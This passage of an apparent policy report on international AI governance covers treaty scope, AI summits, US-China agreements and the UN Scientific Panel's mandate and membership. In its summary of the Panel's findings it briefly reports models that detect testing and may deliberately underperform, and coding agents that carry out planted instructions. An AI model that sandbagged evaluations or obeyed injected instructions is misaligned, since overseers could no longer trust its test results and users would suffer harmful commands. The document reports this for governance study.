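The second illustration has only two states and two clauses. Clause 1 requires common safety tests, and clause 2 sets up a fund for computing power in poorer countries. State A has large AI developers and would pay into the fund. State B has few AI specialists, so it would find the tests expensive, but it would benefit from the fund.

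| | Clause 1: tests | Clause 2: fund | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to state A | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Value to state B | −1 | +3 | +2 |

If the states vote on each clause separately, B vetoes the tests and A vetoes the fund, so a narrow agreement on either one fails. If they vote on both clauses together, each state gains 2 and accepts the broader agreement.

This result holds only if each state gains more from one clause than it loses from the other. If B lost 4 from the tests instead of 1, the pair would leave B worse off by 1, and B would veto it. A state that rejects international oversight on principle will not change its mind for a fund of any size. The states must also trust each other to keep both halves of the bargain, because A is tempted to stop paying once the tests are running.

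The two illustrations reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about adding a clause. In the first, an extra clause can only give each state another reason to refuse, while in the second it wins the missing vote. The two-track compromise could lose this benefit because it would put the tests in one track and the fund in the other. For the bargain to work, someone would have to link the two texts.

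### Scope and depth in international agreements

Political scientists have studied the same problem in trade, arms control and environmental treaties. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), treat an institution's range of issues as something states choose for practical reasons. They conjecture that this range grows when members are many and diverse, when they disagree about who should get what, and when agreements are hard to enforce. Linking issues helps in these cases because negotiators can compensate states that lose on one issue with gains on another.

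AI governance fits all of these conditions, so their reasoning supports a broad scope. Snidal later co-authored *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which recommends a narrow core. The two positions can be reconciled because the paper narrows the core by limiting the members as well as the subjects, and a smaller group has less need of side deals.

The 2001 theory is about states bargaining with each other, so it applies less directly to an advisory body. Experts who serve in a personal capacity cannot offer money in exchange for tests, but they can recommend both in the same report and explain why the tests will not work without the money. This gives negotiators a package to start from.

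Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with many treaties largely because those treaties require little. They define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Counting signatures, like measuring compliance, doesn't show depth. For example, a country without nuclear weapons can promise never to put AI in command of them without changing anything it does. An advisory body that restated red lines everyone already observes would get quick agreement with almost no depth. The agreement might still be useful, because a public promise gives rivals some reassurance and makes it more embarrassing for a later government to change course.

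*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) questions whether an agreement must give up depth to be broad, where "broader" means having more members, not covering more subjects. Many scholars believed that each new member made an agreement shallower, because the terms had to suit the least willing. Gilligan showed that this follows only if all members must adopt the same policy. If some members can take on greater obligations than others, new members need not make the agreement shallower.

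For AI, this suggests giving different duties to different countries. The few states with frontier developers could accept tests before release, while the others could agree to report incidents and receive help to do so. The same agreement could then have a large membership and some demanding obligations. It would still not solve the problem of a frontier state that refuses to accept its duties.

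### Who signed as the summits' agenda widened

The summits might seem to offer a direct test, because their agenda broadened over time and the two leading AI powers signed only some of the declarations.

| Summit | Main subjects | Countries that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 | Yes | No |
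| Paris, 2025 | AI in general, with an emphasis on innovation | About 60 | No | Yes |
| Delhi, 2026 | AI in general, with an emphasis on development and access | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |

The number of countries signing roughly tripled, which fits the claim that broad agendas attract more countries, but the later hosts also invited more. India's summit was the first of the series in the Global South, and Guterres said there that meeting in India brought the conversation "closer to the realities shaping much of the world", according to UN India. A meeting on a narrow topic such as biological weapons might also have drawn 80 signatures if its host had invited that many countries.

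The American and Chinese columns show no relation between the breadth of a text and whether the country signed it. Both countries signed the narrowest text and one of the broadest. The United States changed presidents between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the new vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against excessive regulation. The United States signed an equally broad declaration in Delhi a year later, so breadth cannot be why it did not sign in Paris.

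Britain's decision in Paris is better evidence that a declaration's scope affects who signs it. The British government also declined to sign, explaining that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain had started the summit series, and it rejected a broad text partly because the text gave too little attention to the series' original subject.

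The companies' promises changed as well. In Seoul, they agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. In Delhi, according to Digital Watch, major companies agreed to share data on how people use AI and to develop benchmarks in more languages. Both are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* observes that the change of emphasis between Bletchley and Paris strengthened the assumption that safety delays development. Governments gave the work on severe risks less attention once the agenda broadened, though they did not reject it. This is probably the most serious drawback of breadth in the record, although the change of government in Washington may account for part of the shift.

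### What the United States and China have agreed on

The best evidence for a narrow scope comes from a November 2026 meeting at which Trump rejected general rules on AI but agreed to a specific one with his main rival, Xi Jinping. On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). A day later, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

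Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In a single sentence, he said both that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in *major* military actions. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone that selects its own target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. It therefore lacks the clear test of failure that short agreements are supposed to have. Its depth is also unknown, because nobody outside the two governments can tell whether it restricts anything that either army planned to do.

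Two months earlier, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating. The two sides also agreed on a regular dialogue, with a round due in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue will cover the risks and benefits of AI, so even two rivals free to set their own agenda did not limit their talks to risks.

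The GCSP article argues that governments from Brussels to Abu Dhabi are converging on the same four extreme risks, but its evidence is mostly domestic laws and company frameworks. Two countries can adopt similar rules at home and still refuse to let anyone else check their compliance, so the convergence makes an agreement more plausible but is not itself an agreement. The article also calls all four risks undisputed, then describes loss of control as the most debated of them.

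Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also noticed convergence, but on a longer list of risks. They mentioned biosecurity, cyberattacks, disruption to jobs, harassment with faked images and effects on people's autonomy. Agreement about what is dangerous seems to extend beyond the extreme risks, but agreement about what to do may be easier to reach for the extreme ones.

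### The Bridgetown proposal

Three days after Bessent's announcement, Barbados and the UN jointly hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety organisations, universities and civil society. The number of leaders raising concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week had risen from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

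At the close, Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. A UN report that allAfrica (2026) carried lists its elements:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing AI systems
- explicit standards and safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise apply the first five

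None of the six elements in the proposed framework is a red line. Guterres repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons at the summit, but not as part of the framework. The framework proposes a broad set of measures on fairly few subjects. Five of the elements concern safety, and the sixth would fund the other five. It does not cover jobs, copyright or the environment. In the terms Velasco and colleagues used, its scope is closer to safety alone than to AI in general.

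Reports of the timetable differ. In the allAfrica report, Guterres asks states to *begin discussions*, while in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urges them to *develop* the framework within a year. States could easily begin discussions by November 2027, but finishing a framework with independent oversight by then would be very fast for the UN. After states committed to a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, it took about 17 months to appoint the members, and that panel only writes reports.

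Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley argued on behalf of small and developing countries that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, as 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. This is a stronger argument than a request for a fair share, because a red line against helping terrorists build weapons is of limited use to Barbados if only American and Chinese laboratories can tell whether a model has crossed it.

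Mottley also wanted power over the companies. When an interviewer asked, she said that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency, which she called a "condition of the sale". A list of prohibited capabilities would not provide these rules about liability and contracts, which matter most to countries that buy AI rather than make it.

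Guterres had made a related argument in Geneva in July. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), he said that "safety travels with the technology" if countries test AI systems and judge their risks in the same way, and agree on who is responsible for harm. A country that imports a model would then benefit from others' tests. The benefit depends on the tests reflecting how people there use the model, which is why Guterres also wanted every country to be able to test AI systems under local conditions.

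Developing countries have had little chance to press these points. About two-thirds of the 163 countries at the first Global Dialogue (111, by Guterres's count) had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. According to Digital Watch, Kenyan envoy Philip Thigo complained in Delhi that the structure of international talks had excluded the Global South from conversations about safety.

The Bridgetown summit's call to action consists mostly of requests for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of specialised AI chips, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. None of this obliges anyone to pay. In the second illustration above, state B accepted the tests because the fund was certain, and it would have no reason to accept them if the money were only a hope.

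A broad scope will not satisfy everyone either. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of civil society groups, say that the many AI summits have failed to address the power of large corporations. In a statement published by CIPESA, they ask the Global Dialogue to end what they call AI extractivism. A framework for managing risk does not do this, and governments that host large AI companies would be very unlikely to agree to one that did. However broad the agenda is, it leaves out someone's main concern, so founders who choose a broad scope still have to decide where it ends.

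### Scope or politics

If the United States refuses to join a Bridgetown framework, supporters of narrow scope will say that Guterres asked for too much, but the American record only partly supports this. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on the broad subject of AI opportunity, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a pro-growth approach to AI. The same government voted in the General Assembly against appointing the members of the UN Panel, which cannot make recommendations. In September, Trump brought together leading AI executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

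These decisions all reflect an objection to outside control of American companies, especially by the UN. The number of subjects covered seems to matter much less. The objection would remain if the Bridgetown framework were cut to three red lines but an international body still had to inspect American models. The cut would also remove the framework's support for poorer countries, which is the main reason for most UN members to back it.

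China's choices are political as well. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. China has also been promoting its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. Its officials present it as a way to deepen cooperation on innovation, so China also accepts a broad scope when it is the host.

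The choice of forum may therefore matter more than the choice of scope in getting the two powers to join. They have made their specific promises to each other without the UN. A universal body could leave those promises to them and concentrate on what its other members cannot arrange alone, such as common tests and the staff to run them. A founder who needs both powers to join has more reason to choose a short list, but should first find out whether they object to the length of the list or to the organisation that would apply it.

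In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested another way to deal with reluctant states and companies. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. American companies that sell in Europe would then have a reason to comply whatever their own government thought. This works for a broad standard as well as a narrow one, but only if the countries that impose the condition have markets large enough that companies will not leave, so Barbados could not do it alone.

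## Writing the mandate

Once founders have decided how much a body should cover, they must write that decision into a mandate, which sets the body's subject, output and limits. The UN Panel's mandate is General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It is four pages long and defines the Panel's main task in a single sentence, so changing a few words can add or remove a whole subject.

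### The Panel's task, clause by clause

The Panel must issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Because the mandate is limited to existing research, members can draw on work from anywhere and report every year without their own laboratories. But they cannot run new experiments, and the resolution gives the Panel no power to demand data from companies or governments.

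The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can point out that safety evidence is missing, but it cannot obtain it. This is a serious limit because, as the Panel's preliminary report (2026) found, frontier developers largely design the methods for evaluating the safety of their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel may informally consult outside experts, who could include company staff, but nobody has to answer.

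Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the High-level Advisory Body, raises another difficulty in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. Judging whether an AI policy works requires comparing levels of risk from year to year, but published research may not contain comparable national figures. UN analysts assess the risk of food shortages in each vulnerable country themselves, while governments assess their own epidemic risks and report to the World Health Organization. Fournier-Tombs suggests that observatories at the OECD or UNESCO could monitor AI risk country by country. The Panel could then use their results as existing research without changing the resolution.

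The words *opportunities, risks and impacts* make the mandate broad and protect the Panel from the criticism that it neglects AI's benefits. The International AI Safety Report faced that criticism in 2024, when the Irish representative on its expert panel called the tone of the interim version excessively negative, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). But the UN wording sets no priorities, so the Panel's members have to decide how much attention each subject gets. They made general-purpose systems the main topic of their first report, although the resolution didn't require it.

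The Panel's mandate calls for one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Literally, this means the briefs are part of the annual report. The Panel interprets the phrase as allowing separate briefs, and it published the first, on the Hugging Face incident, between two annual reports. A drafter who wants quick publications should provide for them explicitly.

The resolution contains no procedure for governments to approve the report. Governments can give their views when the co-chairs update the General Assembly, up to twice a year, but the panel's members decide what to publish. Governments therefore cannot weaken a finding, though they can disown it more easily than one they had approved line by line. In the preliminary report, the panel's members describe the content as a broad consensus and do not expect every member to endorse every point.

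### How the military exclusion hardened

Negotiations on the resolution began in January 2025, led by Costa Rica and Spain. The UN General Assembly's second revised draft, from June 2025, mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe the contents of the Global Digital Compact. Under that wording, the Panel could have argued that autonomous weapons were among the risks of AI and so within its task.

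States soon excluded military AI. The third revision, of 24 June, limited the resolution to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN General Assembly's draft of 17 July also applied the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, adding that these "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The adopted text is almost identical on this point.

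| Text | What the military exclusion covers | What states would prepare for the 2027 review |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, June | Nothing; the phrase describes the Compact | A chapter on AI governance |
| Third revision, 24 June | The resolution | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The resolution, the Panel and the Global Dialogue | A negotiated declaration |
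| Adopted text, 26 August | The resolution, the Panel and the Global Dialogue | Common understandings, reached through consultations |

Over the same summer, states restricted what the Panel could study and reduced how much they themselves would have to agree on. They also gave the Panel more freedom in how it works. The June draft did not provide for working groups or outside experts, but the later versions allow both.

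The exclusion is in the preamble, where the General Assembly usually gives background, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that set out its decisions. The Panel still treats it as an explicit limit, and in the preliminary report it excludes military applications, autonomous weapons and any misuse of chemical and biological technology that concerns the military domain.

Because the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technology, the Panel can still examine models that militaries would want. It discusses at length how new models can find weaknesses in software, including a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel also discusses AI help with biological weapons, but only help to non-state actors.

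### Whether a non-prescriptive body can support standards

The June draft already contained the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and states kept it. It leaves the Panel a role in standard-setting, because a standard on a dangerous capability needs several elements, and only one of them is a choice that the Panel may not make.

Defining terms is well within the task of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its September brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concluded in February that current systems lack the capabilities for this. An agent that ignored its operators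 for an afternoon before they shut it down might meet the Panel's definition but not the report's. If a standard required companies to report any loss of control, the number of incidents reported would therefore depend heavily on which definition the standard used. Bengio helps lead both bodies, so this ought to be easy to fix.

The Panel is also allowed to report evidence on thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 novices in 100 can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI, that 20 can do so with a new model, and that a safeguard reduces the 20 to 8. The Panel could report all three figures and their uncertainty, but it could not declare that 8 is low enough, because that depends on what the model is worth to its users, who would suffer from an attack and how much people would give up for more caution. More research would make the estimate of 8 more precise, but it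 would not settle these questions.

The Panel can also report on which safeguards work. For example, it found that adding a human reviewer at the end of an AI agent's work, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It recommends reserving reviewers for tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or results that nobody can yet check automatically. A standards committee could turn this into a requirement with little extra work. It could do the same with the Panel's view that evaluators should assess an AI system as people use it, with its tools and surroundings, and not the model alone.

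These examples are already close to advice, and the Panel goes further elsewhere in the preliminary report. It writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and it calls a UN platform a promising option for talks between developers, governments and scientists. The second remark is awkward coming from a UN body. The Panel is easier to defend when it warns that banning children from all generative AI would cut them off from useful educational and health applications and would not protect adults, because here it is describing the consequences of a policy. A government that cares more about other consequences can still adopt the ban.

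A mandate could allow a body to compare options against a goal that governments have chosen, but not to choose the goal itself. Founders who also want the body to recommend an acceptable level of risk should avoid the UN formula.

### A narrower report with a different sponsor

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned by Britain, has a much lighter mandate. Its secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the report's press release. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the published list includes China but not the United States. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writing team has full discretion over the content.

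| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | General Assembly resolution | 2023 summit and a British commission |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI |
| Who controls the text | The 40 members | An independent writing team under its chair |
| Latest full assessment | July 2026 (preliminary) | February 2026 (second edition) |
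| Length | 58 pages, 386 references | 220 pages, 1,451 references |
| Recommends policy | No | No |

A light mandate is easy to change. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that the report would complement the UN Panel's. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright but kept AI's effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, so even the narrower report extends well beyond weapons and loss of control. The UN Panel, by contrast, would have to ask the General Assembly before dropping opportunities from its subject.

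The writers also publish updates between editions. The second of two in 2025 dealt with technical safeguards and risk management (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025). The drawback is that this arrangement depends on one government's willingness to pay for it.

Like the UN Panel, Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they devote about 50 pages to managing risk, covering company practices, technical safeguards, openly available models and ways for society to absorb the damage when safeguards fail. This is probably the best evidence that a body barred from making recommendations can still cover the material that standards require.

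### The case for two assessments

Before the UN settled its mandate, Pouget and colleagues had argued that no single report could do everything governments wanted. Breadth brings wider support but slows the work. Involving governments in the drafting makes them more likely to accept the findings but also lets them weaken the text. If the writers rely on peer-reviewed research, they miss the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

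The paper therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, involving governments throughout, much as the climate panel does. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, with a permanent host outside the UN. The paper found faults in all three hosts it considered. The network of AI safety institutes represented too few countries, the OECD would struggle to include China as an equal, and the International Science Council depended on funding for individual projects.

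The division of subjects, but not of methods, has turned out much as the paper proposed. The UN created an annual expert report that does not require government approval. The closest precedent in the paper is the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues expected that model to work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee had only 31 member countries. They also feared that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the treatment of risk without gaining the political support that government involvement brings.

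The UN's choice looks better on speed than the proposal. A climate-style assessment that began in 2026 might not appear until 2031 or later, and AI has changed a great deal in the past year. The paper may have been right about political support, since nobody yet knows whether governments will act on findings they did not help write.

The annual Safety Report still has no permanent home outside the British government. Its links with the UN Panel are mostly through people who work on both. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir serve on the Panel and advised on the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel cites that report several times, including on the "evidence dilemma" of whether to act or wait. Pouget and colleagues had warned the UN against relying on a single source for the risks of advanced AI. Because of this overlap, agreement between the Panel's report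 and the Safety Report should not count as independent confirmation.

### What the mandate has produced so far

The UN Panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and released its preliminary report on 1 July. The report has a chapter on each of seven domains:

1. AI science and where it is heading
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
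4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

The central warning on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Unreliable testing is a large part of the problem. Models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests, and they now score so highly on many tests that the results no longer show which model is more capable. Some models can detect when they are being tested and could deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability.

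Protection against misuse is also weak. When attackers planted instructions in documents and code that popular coding agents would read, the agents carried out harmful commands as often as 84% of the time. Developers have almost no control over misuse once they release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They have the most control when they keep the weights to themselves, but the Panel considers even this insufficient. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

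The Panel describes three responses: harder tests in realistic working environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Outside evaluators would need deeper access to companies' models to examine what happens inside them. The evidence on rules and codes is thinner. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely include any measurement of their real-world effects.

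The report includes few controlled comparisons of a safeguard, and one of them concerns school mathematics. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, and those whose AI tutor gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, but the guided hints reduced this harm. The report has no equally clean test of a safeguard against biological weapons or loss of control, partly because such an experiment would be dangerous or impossible.

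The Panel lists seven areas in which it could not reach confident conclusions, two of which matter most for standards. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the Panel could not determine how much this adds to the risk from non-state actors. It also found little evidence about which governance instruments work. Standard-setters need evidence of the added risk to set a well-founded threshold, and evidence about instruments to know what to require of a developer who crosses it. The other five areas are economy-wide productivity, jobs, environmental effects, the global supply chain, and how AI's effects on individuals add up across a society.

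The breadth of the Panel's report has reduced its depth, most clearly on severe risks. Its chapter on security, systems and the environment is three pages long, although the Panel also discusses cyberattacks and agents elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues give seven pages to cyberattacks, seven to biological and chemical risks, and eight to loss of control. By the count in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Bengio and colleagues' report has almost four times as many references as the Panel used for its seven domains.

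The explanation could also be haste rather than the mandate. The Panel had four months from its first meeting, while planning for the 2026 Safety Report began a year before publication. The text shows signs of hurry. According to the summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim applies only to the United States. The next annual report, due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, will be a fairer test of the mandate because the members will have had ten months.

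The broad mandate also let the Panel consider evidence it might have missed under a narrower one. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such an error could kill someone even though it involves no frontier capability. The Panel can keep this breadth and still study a subject in depth, because it can form working groups and devote a brief to a single subject, as it did after the Hugging Face incident.

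### What the text has to settle

The drafters of another mandate could copy much of resolution 79/325, but they would need to answer six questions for themselves.

1. What is the subject, and what defines its edges? An exclusion can depend on a technology, a user or a purpose. A mandate that excluded armed forces as users, for instance, would still cover a civilian laboratory working on a state's weapons, while one that excluded military purposes would not.
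2. What may the body produce? If founders want help with standards, they can authorise it to propose definitions and to compare the likely effects of different thresholds. If they want it to choose a threshold, they need to give it that task explicitly.
3. Who will use the output? A minister needs a short account of what is known and what it would cost to be wrong. An engineer writing a test needs methods, error rates and the conditions under which a result holds, and will get little from the minister's version.
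4. What information can the body ask for, and from whom? Without legal powers over companies, it could still ask governments to promise data from their own safety institutes. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect company data and remove sensitive details before publication. Companies might cooperate if the law required them to report, or protected them when they did.
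5. When is the report due, and how recent must the evidence be? Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 for a report in February 2026. A deadline tied to a meeting should leave time for review and allow an update if something important happens after the cut-off.
6. How will the body work with others on the same subject? The mandate can name the topics it will leave to them and provide for shared meetings or observers. It should also require the body to explain any definition that differs from theirs, because the people who apply the definitions will otherwise have to work out the difference themselves.

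## Choosing members and protecting their independence

A mandate can stop governments from editing a report, as the UN Panel's does, but governments and companies can still influence the report through its authors and funders. Founders make most decisions about membership and funding before the members first meet, and they can't easily replace an expert mid-term.

### Nomination and appointment

The UN held a five-week open call for members of the UN Panel in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years.

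Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations article that his bloc wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link for governments to guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General draws up the list but is to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

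On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN press account of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

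The American representative had asked for the vote. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so her objection to regulation applies better to what the Panel might lead to than to the Panel itself. The United States had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, two of the 40 members are American. The representative's reported objections did not concern any candidate.

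Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, who its delegate said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine had joined a European statement welcoming the Panel, but it could only register its objection by withholding its vote from all 40 people. A single vote on the whole list prevents governments from rejecting individual scientists they dislike, but it also leaves no opportunity to examine a plausible conflict of interest. Founders could keep the single vote and let an independent committee hear objections to individual candidates beforehand.

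### Seats and balance

The resolution calls for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, regional and gender balance, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members selected were 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. They elected two co-chairs, Bengio from a developed country and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, from a developing one.

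Most countries have no national on the 40-member Panel. At a UN press briefing in July 2026, Ressa said the members came from 37 countries (she had said 33 in June), which leaves more than 150 unrepresented. A larger body would include more countries, but drafting would be harder. The Panel is also small for the range of its subjects. It divided itself into seven working groups, which would average fewer than six people each if every member joined one, so its treatment of a specialised subject may depend on one or two people.

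The limit on affiliations applies to each employer separately, so twenty AI companies could fill all 40 seats with two employees each without breaking the rule. By Oweke's count, only four members of the actual Panel work mainly for large American technology companies. Founders of an advisory body who want to limit the industry's influence need a cap on the sector as a whole.

Members serve in a personal capacity, meaning that they do not represent a government or an employer. This rules out formal instructions, but members who still work for a company or ministry have reason to care what their superiors think.

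### Disclosing interests

Candidates for the UN Panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the UN General Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it did not specify what should happen when they reveal a problem.

Other scientific bodies vary widely in how open they are. The comparison below comes from *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). The information on the EU's panel of 60 AI experts comes from *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

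| Body | Treatment of experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Public, in a searchable database |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Public |
| World Health Organization | Disclosed before meetings and reports |
| IPCC, the UN's climate panel | Confidential, with review by a standing committee |
| UN Panel | Required at nomination and afterwards; absent from the first report |

Public declarations of interests let journalists and rival scientists look for omissions, though they may deter some experts who value their privacy. Confidential review can also work if the committee has the power to exclude a member from work on a subject. Disclosure alone does much less, because a member who discloses shares in an AI company still has the same incentives when the Panel discusses that company.

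Declarations should also cover interests unrelated to profit. The UN's *Panel Members* page describes Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI. The role is part of his expertise, but it also gives him a professional stake in how much attention governments pay to AI safety.

### Paying for the work

The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", so the Panel received no new budget. Its resolution also encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind help.

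Working within existing resources can make a body more dependent on donors, even though it sounds like a protection against them. Spain hosted the members in Madrid in April 2026. In June, Bengio told governments that the meeting had been crucial to the report and asked them to fund more such meetings, according to the transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). By then, most members were attending two or three meetings a week. The resolution does not mention paying them, which favours experts whose employers can spare them.

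Money also affects who runs the secretariat. Oweke reports that UN agencies compete for a shrinking pool of donations and sometimes lobby governments to protect their own mandates. Governments therefore did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on staff from across the UN. The Office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat formally separated from that work, and contributions pooled so that no government pays for a particular output.

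### Who approves the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. Oweke and Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describe the main steps:

1. Governments help to define the questions that a report will answer.
2. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau of experts selects the authors for their knowledge and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
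3. The authors assess existing research in three working groups: the physical science, the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, and ways to limit it. They look for agreement through discussion and do not vote. Where they remain uncertain, they use standard terms that correspond to ranges of probability.
4. Outside experts and governments review the drafts.
5. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the authors remain responsible for the scientific conclusions.

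Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science later, since its own delegates accepted each sentence. Negotiators can then focus on what to do. Bommasani links the IPCC's reports closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, although governments might have used the reports just as much without approving them.

Government approval slows the work and also lets governments weaken sentences they find inconvenient. Tucker and colleagues consider this influence the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence, ahead of its funding.

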